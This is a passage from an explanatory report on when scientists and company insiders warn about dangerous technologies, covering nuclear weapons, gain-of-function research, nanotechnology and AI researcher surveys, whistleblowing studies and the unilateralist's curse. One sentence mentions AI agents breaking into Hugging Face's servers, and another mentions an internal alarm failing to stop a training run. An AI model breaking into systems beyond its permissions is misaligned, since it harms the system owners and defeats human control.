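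Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, was among the doubters far from the work. He wanted the United States to rely more on bombers and made the missiles' unproven accuracy a campaign issue, according to *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a post on a reading group's blog.

If MacKenzie is right, builders should have more doubts than the managers, officers and customers who rely on their work. This is compatible with the surveys in which experts are more optimistic than the public, because most members of the public, unlike these groups, are not committed users.

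But the engineers doubted that the missiles would hit their targets, and someone can doubt that without fearing a catastrophe. Doubt about performance becomes a reason to warn when safety depends on the doubtful part, such as an air filter in a virus laboratory. Evan Hubinger expressed doubt about a safeguard he was employed to develop when he remarked that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

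Builders may also share their doubts with only a few people. In a later interview, *STS and its Challenging Obligations* (Schyfter and MacKenzie, 2018), MacKenzie recalled that the people he met in the nuclear weapons complex faced harsh criminal penalties for revealing secrets. They were careful to follow the rules, but even talking to a sociologist carried some risk.

The reading group objected that the graph treats closeness and loyalty as the same thing. Goldwater doubted the missiles because he preferred bombers, not because he was far from the laboratories, since plenty of people were equally far away and had no opinion. According to MacKenzie, quoted in a student essay on MIT OpenCourseWare, people used doubts about accuracy to argue for bombers, for bigger warheads, and for cancelling the MX missile. An engineer promoting a rival guidance system would be close to the work but have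 a motive to find fault with it. Knowing what people want, as well as how close they are to the work, therefore helps predict who will doubt a technology.

### When users see the faults first

In 2005 the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen questioned the assumption that makers are the best judges of their technology's accuracy. She observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. The modellers built general circulation models, computer programs that project how greenhouse gases will change the climate. Lahsen concluded that the modellers were sometimes less able than some of the models' users to identify the models' shortcomings.

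One likely reason is that the users know more about the real thing being simulated than the makers do. A scientist who has spent years measuring real clouds may notice at once that the simulated ones behave oddly, while a programmer who spent that time getting the simulation to run has had less chance to notice and perhaps wants to less.

Lahsen also found it hard to separate makers from users, because people in several places contribute to a climate model. Someone who writes the ocean simulation may rely on a colleague's atmosphere simulation without knowing its weaknesses. That person makes one part and uses another, so the trough would predict that they doubt the ocean simulation but trust the atmosphere simulation.

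Lahsen's conclusion covers only some modellers and some users in one field, so it does not establish that builders are generally overconfident. But it fits the planning of mirror bacteria without an immunologist and the lithium mistake at Castle Bravo. Builders may be the first to doubt a part they have struggled with, but they have no such advantage in recognising dangers outside their specialty.

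### Who signed which petition

Hundreds of scientists publicly took a side when the Cambridge Working Group criticised the riskiest pathogen experiments and Scientists for Science defended them, which offers a rare chance to test these ideas with numbers. In *Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017) matched 378 signers with 19,257 of their publications.

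The researchers used the publications' author lists to find out who had worked with whom before the dispute began. To identify what each person studied, they sorted the texts into eight specialties with a topic model (a program that groups documents by the words they tend to share). They then estimated how specialty and past collaborators changed the probability that someone had signed one statement rather than the other, allowing for differences in sex, country, qualifications, length of career, and numbers of publications and collaborators.

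Scientists who had published more in virology or immunology were more likely to have signed the defence. The link was weaker for cellular biochemistry. Critics were more likely to have worked on public health, evolutionary genetics, HIV vaccines and drugs, or the social side of health care. Collaborators tended to sign the same statement.

These patterns overlap, since virologists mostly write papers with other virologists. When Edelmann and colleagues put specialty and collaborators into the same model, specialty remained a good predictor of who defended the research, and having collaborators among the defenders added much less. Among critics, having collaborators who had signed the critical statement remained a strong predictor, but specialty predicted almost nothing.

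Edelmann and colleagues had expected collaborators to matter more to people without direct expertise, because people usually give more weight to advice on subjects they know less about. But the critics did not necessarily rely on their friends, or the defenders on their knowledge, because collaborators can end up on the same list without influencing each other's opinions. They may have chosen to work together because they already thought alike. Petition organisers also tend to ask people they know, so an epidemiologist who had worried about the experiments since 2011 might have signed only when a former co-author sent the link.

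Money does not explain the defenders' position in any simple way. Edelmann and colleagues point out that the vast majority of people on both sides had no direct stake in gain-of-function research. But virologists had a wider stake, because restrictions could spread to related work, as they soon did to Andrew Pekosz's research on seasonal flu.

### Knowledge of safeguards or too much trust in them

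The scientists closest to the experiments were the most comfortable with them, and there are two ways to explain this. Edelmann and colleagues lean towards the kinder explanation, that virologists and immunologists are more familiar with laboratory precautions and so judge the risk to be acceptable. Someone who works with dangerous viruses every week knows how many things would have to go wrong before one escaped, which a public health researcher who reads about an accident in the news may not know.

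Alternatively, daily work with viruses may have made people trust the precautions more than the evidence justified, because years without an accident can feel like proof of safety even when accidents are merely rare. The American laboratory lapses of 2014 had shown that such trust could be misplaced.

Edelmann and colleagues' data don't show which explanation is right, because both predict that virologists will be more confident. The data record what people studied, whom they worked with and which statement they signed, but not how much each person knew about containment or how large the risk was. A better test would be to ask both groups to estimate how often a particular type of accident happens, then compare their estimates with good accident records. The first explanation would gain support if the virologists came closer, and the second if they guessed too low.

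The sample also leaves out everyone who signed neither statement. A virologist who had doubts but didn't want to fall out with colleagues would probably have stayed silent, which would make virologists look more united than they were.

The expected harm from an experiment is roughly the chance that the virus escapes multiplied by the damage it would do if it did, so even perfect knowledge of containment would answer only half of the question. Virologists who handle the viruses usually know more about the chance of escape, and epidemiologists know more about the damage. Neither group is closest to the whole risk, so it is misleading to treat the critics as merely further from the subject.

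The certainty trough does not give a clear prediction here either. Virologists make altered viruses, so as builders they should have had more doubts. But most of them use safety cabinets and air filters that other people designed and tested, which makes them committed users of containment, who should be confident. Because the idea can account for either result, it is hard to refute. Safety engineers who build and inspect the laboratories would be a fairer test, because they make the equipment that everyone else trusted.

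### The nanotechnology exception

Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter on the scale of molecules, is the best-documented case in which working scientists worried more than the public. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007) gives figures from the survey by Scheufele and colleagues for the two worries that were more common among scientists. More than 30% of the scientists were concerned about health, compared with 20% of the public, and 20% were concerned about pollution, compared with 15%. Given the sample sizes, the difference over health is much too large to be chance, but the difference over pollution is only just statistically significant.

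These were experienced researchers. Scheufele and colleagues started from over 90,000 publications and selected American scientists whose nanotechnology work had been cited at least five times. They excluded the few students who were lead authors, since many had moved and were hard to find.

The scientists' worries were specific. ASU News' *Nanotech's impacts worry scientists* explains, "The research hasn't been done." People who make tiny particles are well placed to know that nobody has tested what they do in a lung or a river, just as guidance engineers knew which parts of their estimate were guesswork.

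The scientists were less concerned than the public about the other five risks in the survey, which included terrorism, an arms race and self-replicating robots. The robots were the science-fiction version of a nanotechnology catastrophe. According to a summary from the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a US government programme, about one researcher in twenty saw them as a risk, compared with one member of the public in ten. The exception therefore covers pollution and illness, but not the most catastrophic possibilities on the list.

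The scientists were also not clearly ahead of everyone else. By November 2006 an environmental group was lobbying the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles. Scheufele and colleagues did not think lobbying alone explained the scientists' concern, but their survey could not show how much of that concern came from laboratory work.

### What AI researchers worry about

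In March 2026, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published the largest survey to ask AI researchers about their concerns. In June and July 2024, they had invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses. Of these researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Another 9% of the researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public.

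The two groups differed more about benefits than about harms. More than a third of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. When asked to pick possible harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 free-text answers by hand. About 11% mentioned malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI, and 3% mentioned either advanced AI or the loss of human agency. Together, these last three groups make up at most about one answer in ten that concerned the kind of danger Hinton and Bengio describe.

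But when the research group AI Impacts directly asked AI researchers in 2023 for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median answer was 5%. The survey had 2,778 participants. The question also covered outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future.

The results are compatible because the questions measure different things. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance, consider that alarmingly high, and still name misinformation as the main worry because it is already happening. Asking for a probability also makes people consider something they might never have brought up, and many will give a small round number for an event whose likelihood they can't estimate. In Ezra Karger's research, the public's estimate of this risk fell sharply after respondents saw the odds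 of other unlikely events. Nobody has shown that experts' answers would fall as far, but a median of 5% is probably less reliable than it looks.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that questions like AI Impacts' treat researchers as if they could see the future, and that a median hides how much they disagree. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. An open question is biased too, because it records only each person's main worry. But it is more useful for predicting who will warn, because people usually warn about things they think of without prompting. About 125 of those who answered thought of existential risk.

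O'Donovan and colleagues believe their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people further from research are more certain about it. The survey is not a good test of this because it measured worries and hopes rather than certainty, and it had no separate sample of the executives, investors and business customers whom MacKenzie would expect to be most confident. The public is further from AI than the researchers are and is much less enthusiastic about it.

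Company researchers were more likely than researchers elsewhere to say that hype worried them most (7% to 4%), which fits MacKenzie's picture of makers who know how shaky the performance claims are. They were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, which fits insider optimism. So doubts about whether AI works as advertised did not go together with greater fear of it. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk was the main worry of about 3% of researchers both in universities and in industry.

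"Industry" includes many people who never work on the most advanced systems. A company researcher who improves product recommendations may know no more than a professor about how an unreleased model behaves. The survey also took place two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, so it does not measure what the people who build such agents think now.

This worry was more closely related to what researchers expected of AI than to where they worked. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable. The survey didn't define the term, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% compared with 1%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

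## When insiders speak: knowledge, cost and channels

Distance from the work only roughly predicts who will warn, so other circumstances must matter too. The table gives short answers to the first section's five questions for each case.

| Case | Who raised it first on record | How close to the work | What they stood to lose | Whom they told, in order | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
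| Igniting the atmosphere, 1942 | Edward Teller | Builder | Almost nothing | Project colleagues, then Compton | Calculations found no danger; the test went ahead |
| A bomb from a chain reaction, 1933–1940 | H. G. Wells in a 1914 novel; Leo Szilard with a mechanism in 1933 | Wells an outsider, Szilard a builder | Szilard: colleagues' trust | British officials and physicists, then Roosevelt | Physicists withheld some papers; Roosevelt's officials set up a committee |
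| Use of the bomb and an arms race, 1944–1945 | Niels Bohr, then Franck's committee | Project adviser, then builders | Superiors' goodwill; prison if they went to the press | Heads of government, then officials | Nothing before Hiroshima |
| Recombinant DNA, 1971–1975 | Robert Pollack | Adjacent scientist; Paul Berg, a builder, followed | Pollack: little. Berg: his own experiments | Berg, then other scientists, then the public | A moratorium, then safety rules |
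| H5N1 experiments, 2011–2014 | A National Academies committee in general terms; Thomas Inglesby on these experiments | Inglesby an adjacent scientist | Some colleagues' goodwill | The public and journals, then officials | A US funding pause |
| Mirror bacteria, 1992–2024 | James Brewster and Michael Laskowski | Adjacent scientists; builders joined by 2024 | Builders: a project they had hoped to do | In the 2020s: specialists, then officials, then the public | Several funders ruled it out; no binding ban |
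| Extinction from AI, 1951–2023 | Samuel Butler in an 1872 novel; Alan Turing in 1951 | An outsider, then a computing pioneer; builders in 2023 | Hinton and Bengio: pride in their life's work | Mostly the public | A joint statement and a summit; development continued |
| AI company staff, 2024–2026 | Outsiders made the general case; staff added inside facts | Builders and safety staff | Jobs and shares | Employers, then the public | OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism; California protected some staff |
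| Ozone layer, 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland | Adjacent scientists | No known stake in CFCs | Readers of *Nature* | Limits on CFCs |
| Nuclear winter, 1982 | Paul Crutzen and John Birks | Adjacent scientists | No known stake in weapons | Readers of a Swedish journal | Weapons laboratories studied smoke |
| Global warming and Exxon, 1977 | Independent scientists from 1970; James Black inside Exxon | Black a company scientist | Unknown | Black: Exxon's managers | Exxon funded research; executives later disputed such findings in public |

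Six conditions might explain why some insiders spoke and others did not. Each has at least one case that supports it and at least one that is hard to reconcile with it.

### What the insider has just learned

An insider who alone knows of a danger cannot leave the warning to someone else. In 1942 hardly anyone outside the secret bomb projects could have asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the air. Research on corporate fraud partly supports this. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Inside information raised the chance of exposing a fraud by 15 percentage points. But the researchers could not detect this advantage when they gave more weight to the frauds with the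 largest fines and settlements, perhaps because outsiders have more reason to investigate a big fraud.

Molina and Rowland needed no inside information to warn about the ozone layer. Exxon's executives had plenty, and contradicted it.

A sudden result can make a distant danger seem close. After Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934, other scientists mostly took no interest in his concern for at least five years, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016). The British War Office refused to keep his patent secret, and the Admiralty agreed to do so only in 1936. But within months of learning that uranium atoms split, physicists in Britain and America agreed to withhold papers.

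Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, found a similar pattern in six attempts by scientists or companies to control a dangerous technology themselves. The successful attempts followed events that made the risk seem plausible, while an attempt in nanotechnology, which had no such event, failed. Loke suspected that abstract arguments about distant dangers would rarely be enough. Mirror bacteria, which were not among the six cases, are a counterexample. Scientists who had wanted to build them changed their minds after months of discussion, without any alarming experiment. The H5N1 case also departs from the pattern, because the flu researchers produced an alarming result themselves and then defended the work.

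Contact with another discipline helped Janet Mertz and John Glass. Mertz had not seriously considered the cancer hazard until she took a course taught by a cancer researcher, and a microbiologist came to see Glass. Such contact had much less effect on DuPont, which resisted Molina and Rowland's argument for years. DuPont had a large business to protect, while Mertz could drop one experiment and keep her career.

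### Cost, meetings and precedent

Several of these insiders seem to have had little to lose by speaking out. Geoffrey Hinton was near the end of his career, the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work on the bomb, and nobody was selling mirror bacteria. But Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon spoke out at real financial cost or risk. Szilard risked his freedom as well as his colleagues' trust. Physics Today reports that he gave so much unsolicited advice that General Groves once wanted to imprison him as a security risk, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, prevented it.

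Meetings give people a place to voice doubts. A short discussion at the 1973 Gordon Conference led to a public letter about recombinant DNA. But a meeting is little help if the people who could spot the problem aren't there, as the 2019 meeting on mirror bacteria showed. Officials can also use a committee as an excuse to ignore everyone else, as they used the Scientific Panel to ignore Szilard's petition.

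Later scientists could also look to the atomic bomb for a precedent, as Pollack and Yoshua Bengio did. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* describes scientists raising the alarm, particularly after the Manhattan Project, as a prominent story in discussions of extinction risk, and lists Oppenheimer, Szilard and Fermi as well-known examples. The record from 1945 complicates this story, because Oppenheimer and Fermi had both supported direct military use of the bomb. Szilard acted without a scientific precedent, though he had read Wells. Some scientists reject the precedent they are offered. The virologists who defended the H5N1 experiments, for example, rejected the comparison with Asilomar.

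None of the six conditions is necessary or sufficient. There are too few cases to tell how much each one matters, and Loke reached the same conclusion about the smaller set. The table also leaves out laboratories where every condition was met but nobody spoke. Ord recommends reading the history of the atomic bomb as another traveller's account of "a nearby land", not as a map, and these comparisons can't support much more than that.

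### Exit, voice and loyalty

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and gives them more reason to try voice first.

Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project in 1944, while Evan Hubinger spoke out and stayed at Anthropic. Coxon both resigned and spoke out, and his resignation helped draw attention to what he said.

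Hirschman (1980), in an essay also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, argued that voice supplies much richer information than silent exit. A manager who sees someone leave may not learn what was wrong, or even that anything was. Rotblat's colleagues could learn very little from his departure, because the authorities did not allow him to discuss it with them. OpenAI's old exit agreement could have had a similar effect, by making former staff pay for speaking out after they left.

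Loyalty can also keep people quiet. An employee who complains may look disloyal to the person who decides on promotions, a risk that a customer complaining to a shop doesn't face.

### Why employees report or stay silent

*Distinguishing voice and silence at work* reports a meta-analysis in which speaking up and holding back were nearly independent, with a correlation of only −0.15. An employee can make suggestions every week and still keep quiet about the most important problem.

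Speaking up was more closely related to believing it would have an effect, and silence to feeling unsafe. The researchers found the same pattern when they followed employees for six months, and *When is silence golden?*, another meta-analysis, also links silence to a lack of safety. If these relationships are causal, a company that convincingly promises not to punish anyone who speaks up may reduce silence but still hear few warnings, because its staff doubt that anyone will act on them.

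Employees often have grounds to fear both being ignored and facing retaliation. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied employees who had sued firms for allegedly defrauding the US government. According to the employees, most firms had ignored the problem, and only 6% had opened an internal investigation. More than a third of the employees said the firm had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation.

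The lasting financial damage was smaller than those figures suggest. The whistleblowers' long-term annual income was about 8.6% lower than that of similar colleagues at the same firms. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers inferred income from the neighbourhood where each person lived. Someone who took a large pay cut but kept the same house might show no loss.

Rewards also affect whether insiders speak. The law under which these employees sued gives successful whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, usually 15% to 30%. Such suits are more common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in their sample, compared with 14% in other industries. Someone who helps prevent a catastrophe cannot collect such a reward, because there is no stolen money to recover.

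People's statements about whether they would report wrongdoing are an unreliable guide to whether they will. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 26 samples with 18,781 people and found that features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to an intention to report than to actual reporting. So an AI researcher who sincerely promises to speak out may still not do it.

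### A rule for deciding

People's expectations about effect and safety correspond to the two sides of a simple rule. A person should speak if

*p × q × V > C,*

where *p* is the probability of harm that the person believes in, *q* is the chance that speaking averts it, *V* is the value of averting it and *C* is the personal cost of speaking.

Suppose a mid-career employee of an AI company and a retired professor both believe there is a 10% chance of a disaster. Each thinks speaking publicly has a one in 1,000 chance of averting it, and each values averting it at $1 billion. Speaking is worth 0.1 × 0.001 × $1 billion, or $100,000, to each of them.

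The employee and the professor hold the same belief about the danger. The employee earns $350,000 a year, and losing 8.6% of that for ten years would cost about $300,000, so the employee keeps quiet. The professor, who might lose $10,000 in consulting fees, gives a warning.

Each would speak once their estimated probability of disaster reached *C* divided by *q × V*, which is 1% for the professor and 30% for the employee. By this rule, someone with $1.7 million at stake, as Kokotajlo had, would keep quiet even if certain of disaster, because speaking would be worth at most $1 million. Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's terms anyway, so he must have used different numbers or a different rule.

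The answer depends heavily on guesses. If the employee could describe a failed safety test unknown outside the company, *q* might be one in 200. Speaking would then be worth $500,000, and the employee should do it. Anonymity reduces the cost. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, the employee was not publicly identified in 45% of the frauds that employees exposed. But outsiders find an anonymous claim harder to check, which also reduces *q*.

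A billion dollars is also a low value for a catastrophe. If the employee expected a million deaths and valued each life at $10 million, *V* would be $10 trillion, and even a 0.003% chance of disaster would justify speaking. People who believe in a serious risk of catastrophe and still keep quiet must therefore care far more about their own losses than about strangers' lives, or think speaking is almost useless, or have a reason the rule omits.

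### How much speaking achieved

The chance that speaking out averts a disaster is hard to estimate, even decades later. In two case studies for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, Katja Grace tried to establish what Szilard and the Asilomar scientists achieved.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Szilard summarises the first. Grace concluded that his campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German bomb project, though this may have mattered little because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. His and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt led to a government committee, but apparently not to the later acceleration of American work. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* instead traces the Manhattan Project back to the letter, much as Gest does. The committee did very little at first, which supports Grace's view, but the project might still have begun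 later without the letter.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Asilomar describes the feared dangers as "effectively nonexistent". Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. Grace found that the conference nevertheless seems to have improved general laboratory safety and plausibly averted regulation, which may or may not have been good for society. A calculation based on the true probability of harm, which was close to zero, would have missed these effects and the burden the rules placed on other researchers.

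### What the rule leaves out

Keeping quiet can also harm an insider, which the rule leaves out. For many employees in the fraud study, the more important benefit of reporting was avoiding legal liability for their own part in the fraud. Berg wrote that the scientists at Asilomar had a stake in not leaving others to set the rules for their research, and Loke found that the threat of regulation probably encouraged several later attempts at self-control. A person who expects to suffer by keeping quiet should subtract that harm from the harm they expect from speaking.

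Duty is harder to fit into the rule. Szilard circulated his petition out of duty and did not expect it to succeed, so *q* was close to zero and, under the rule, he should not have bothered. Hirschman suggests another motive: people who care deeply about a public cause can find working for it "the next best thing" to achieving it, so the effort becomes part of the reward. This may explain why some people warn with little hope of success, and also why others might enjoy warning more than the evidence justifies.

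Hirschman also describes an opposing temptation to let somebody else take the risk of speaking, because everyone benefits from a good public policy, including people who did nothing to bring it about. If a thousand employees share a worry, each can reason that one of the other 999 will speak.

Loyalty can stop someone from speaking even when speaking would cost them no money. A scientist may not want to embarrass friends, break a promise of confidentiality or weaken a country at war. One could assign these feelings a value and add it to *C*, but many people would regard a promise as a reason in itself to stay silent, whatever that value.

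A warning can also spread the danger. Szilard and Einstein's letter about a possible German bomb suggested that America pursue one too. If *r* is the chance that a warning itself brings about the disaster, the rule becomes

*(p × q − r) × V > C.*

In the example, *p × q* is one in 10,000. If a public warning has even that small a chance of leading someone to cause the disaster, neither the employee nor the professor should give one, however little it would harm them to do so.

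Insiders who hesitate to publish a warning might still tell a smaller audience, as David Relman and his colleagues did before they published their argument about mirror bacteria. Relman's group had less reason to fear publication than the reviewers of the H5N1 papers. Nobody could yet make mirror bacteria, while a skilled virologist might have been able to start copying the flu experiments at once.

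## How much an insider's warning proves

A large field can produce an early warning even if nearly everyone in it is optimistic.

Suppose 1,000 people work on a technology, and each has a 0.5% chance of publicly warning that it could cause a catastrophe. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one warning is about 99%. Suppose also that 50 outsiders follow the field closely, and each has a 5% chance of warning. The chance that at least one of them does is about 92%. The insiders are therefore more likely to produce a warning, even though each insider is only a tenth as likely to warn as each outsider. If warnings come at random times over the same period, the first will come from an insider about two times in three.

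The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they rarely do. If the insiders belong to 20 laboratories and everyone in a laboratory reacts alike, there are only 20 separate decisions, and the chance of a warning falls to about 10%. If the outsiders belong to five organisations whose members also react alike, their chance falls to about 23%, which makes them more likely than the insiders to warn. Secrecy rules and contracts like OpenAI's old ban on criticism can make colleagues react alike, because they discourage a whole workforce at once.

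### What one warning adds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a warning should change someone's mind:

*odds after the warning = odds before it × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not).*

Someone who thinks a technology has a 5% chance of being dangerous puts the odds at 1 to 19. If a warning is four times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, hearing one raises the odds to 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4 in 23, or about 17%.

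A danger can still be unlikely after an expert has warned of it. Suppose there are 1,000 lines of research, of which 50 are dangerous. If insiders warn about 40% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones, they will give 20 correct warnings and 95 false ones. The insiders are fairly good at spotting danger, but harmless research is so much more common that most of their warnings are wrong.

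A 17% chance can still justify precautions. *False alarms and close calls* reports that only about one in four American tornado warnings in 2003 preceded a tornado that the National Weather Service could verify, though it argues that official counts misrepresent the number of real false alarms. Sheltering in a basement for an hour is worthwhile at those odds. Abandoning a field of research is a much greater sacrifice, so whether the odds justify a precaution depends on what it involves.

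The ratio of 4 is only an illustration, and it should be higher when a warning goes against the speaker's interests. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's model of political advice to foreign policy. An adviser known to favour a policy can alert a leader to its dangers by unexpectedly opposing it, which is more informative than opposition from a neutral adviser.

An insider's warning can be strong evidence because someone who wants a project to continue will seldom raise a false alarm about it. Suppose a builder would warn about 20% of real dangers but only 1% of imaginary ones. The builder's warning is then 20 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises a 5% probability of danger to 51%. A campaigner who would warn about 90% of real dangers and 60% of imaginary ones misses far fewer real dangers, but the campaigner's warning is only 1.5 times as likely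 if the danger is real, so it raises the same 5% probability to just 7%.

American courts use a similar idea. They normally exclude second-hand testimony, but a rule quoted by the Tenth Circuit (2015) makes an exception for certain statements against the speaker's own interest, if the speaker cannot testify and a reasonable person would have made the statement only if they believed it. The rule tests sincerity, which is enough when someone admits to something they did, but a sincere forecast can still be wrong. Paul Berg gave up experiments because of a danger that later tests made look very unlikely, and his sacrifice proved only that he was worried. It is less clear that the heads of AI companies pass the sincerity test, since their warnings may also help their businesses.

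### Why a large field always produces alarms

Suppose the 0.5% in the first example is each insider's chance of warning about a harmless technology, and that a real danger would raise it to 2%. If someone picks one insider in advance and that person warns, the ratio is 4. But if the public waits for any of the 1,000 to speak, it will hear a warning 99% of the time when the technology is harmless and practically always when it is dangerous. The ratio is then barely above 1, so the fact that some insider has warned is almost no evidence of danger.

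The number of warnings is more informative than any single warning. If a harmless technology would produce about 5 warnings on average and a dangerous one about 20, then 11 or more would point towards danger, and 10 or fewer would be mildly or even strongly reassuring. In practice, nobody knows how many false alarms a field normally produces, so any particular number is hard to interpret.

Scientific results have the same problem. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that a finding is less likely to be true when more teams are looking for one. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that replication makes a finding much more likely to be true. They cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times were consistently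 replicated. A second independent warning helps as a replication does. If each warning has a ratio of 4, their combined ratio is 16, which would raise a 5% probability to 46%.

The warnings about AI in September 2026 were not independent in this sense. Axios noted that Jacob Coxon and his colleagues spoke out days after Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said AI was entering a frightening phase. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) listed nine experts and reported that Coxon's post had prompted others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak out.

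Some of these people had reached their views long before Coxon's post. Two days after it, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who had long written about losing control of AI, saw a "meaningful risk" of it happening very soon. Coxon probably influenced the timing of many of their statements more than their beliefs. But people who work together share arguments and test results, so nine warnings in a week are much weaker evidence than nine people reaching the same conclusion separately.

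### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a more general form of this problem. Several people can each take an action that would affect everyone. Each estimates the action's value to the common good, with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive.

Suppose the action is harmful by one standard deviation of the errors in people's estimates. If those errors follow a normal distribution, one person has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the action is good. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The harm comes from leaving the decision to whoever has the most favourable estimate, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

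Bostrom and his co-authors contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to get further above it. On average, the highest of ten estimates is about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2 too high. Any insider can publish a warning, so the first to do so probably overestimates the danger, or the good that a warning will do.

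Joseph Rotblat is one of Bostrom and colleagues' possible examples. In 1939 he realised that uranium might make an extraordinarily powerful bomb, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and by Bostrom and colleagues' account this started the British bomb project. He later came to think he had overestimated the German threat.

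The unilateralist's curse applies just as much to people who build dangerous things. If any of 20 laboratories could do a risky experiment, the one least worried about it will decide whether it happens. A single dissenter can also wreck an agreement that needs everyone, as Frédéric Joliot's group did when it refused to join Leo Szilard's secrecy pact. So although the curse is a reason to discount a lone warning, it is also a reason not to let one laboratory go ahead on its own judgment.

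Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their reasoning, take a vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, each of four people should act only if the benefit appears to be at least one standard deviation above zero. They cite the recombinant DNA moratorium as a case where scientists agreed to wait and decide together.

One counterexample to the unilateralist's curse is Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that the curse can do good where other pressures make people too reluctant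 to act alone. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action more broadly.

Those pressures are strong for insiders, who may lose jobs, shares or friends by speaking, so fields probably produce fewer needless warnings than the model predicts. The model also assumes that everyone's information is equally good. David Robinson knew that an alarm at OpenAI had failed to stop a training run, and people who know such things may be more worried than others because they are better informed. A warning that includes a fact others can check therefore deserves a much smaller discount than one that gives only a probability.

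### How the warnings turned out

The historical cases give a rough idea of how often such warnings are right. The table includes warnings from scientists in adjacent fields, and its verdicts are about whether the danger was real, not whether the warning was reasonable at the time.

| Warning | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb from a chain reaction, 1933 | Confirmed | The Trinity test of 1945 |
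| A nuclear arms race, 1945 | Confirmed | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, though nobody has attacked American cities with one |
| Damage to the ozone layer, 1974 | Confirmed | Scientists found the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 |
| Global warming, 1970s | Confirmed | Temperatures rose about as fast as forecast |
| Igniting the atmosphere, 1942 | Unfounded | Air loses energy faster than fusion can replace it |
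| Recombinant DNA, 1971–1974 | Overstated | Hundreds of millions of experiments caused no documented public harm |
| Nuclear winter, 1982 | Undecided | Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere |
| H5N1 experiments, 2011 | Undecided | The altered viruses have caused no pandemic, but researchers and governments restricted the work |
| Mirror bacteria, 1992 and 2024 | Undecided | Nobody has made one |
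| Human extinction from AI, 1951 onwards | Undecided | The systems that people fear may still be to come |

Of the six warnings with a clear outcome, four were right. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports a similar proportion in a larger sample. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 controversial health warnings from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were right more often than those from government agents or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was right. Isolated warnings were right more often than those that appeared amid news of other threats, which is a reason for some caution about the cluster of AI warnings in 2026.

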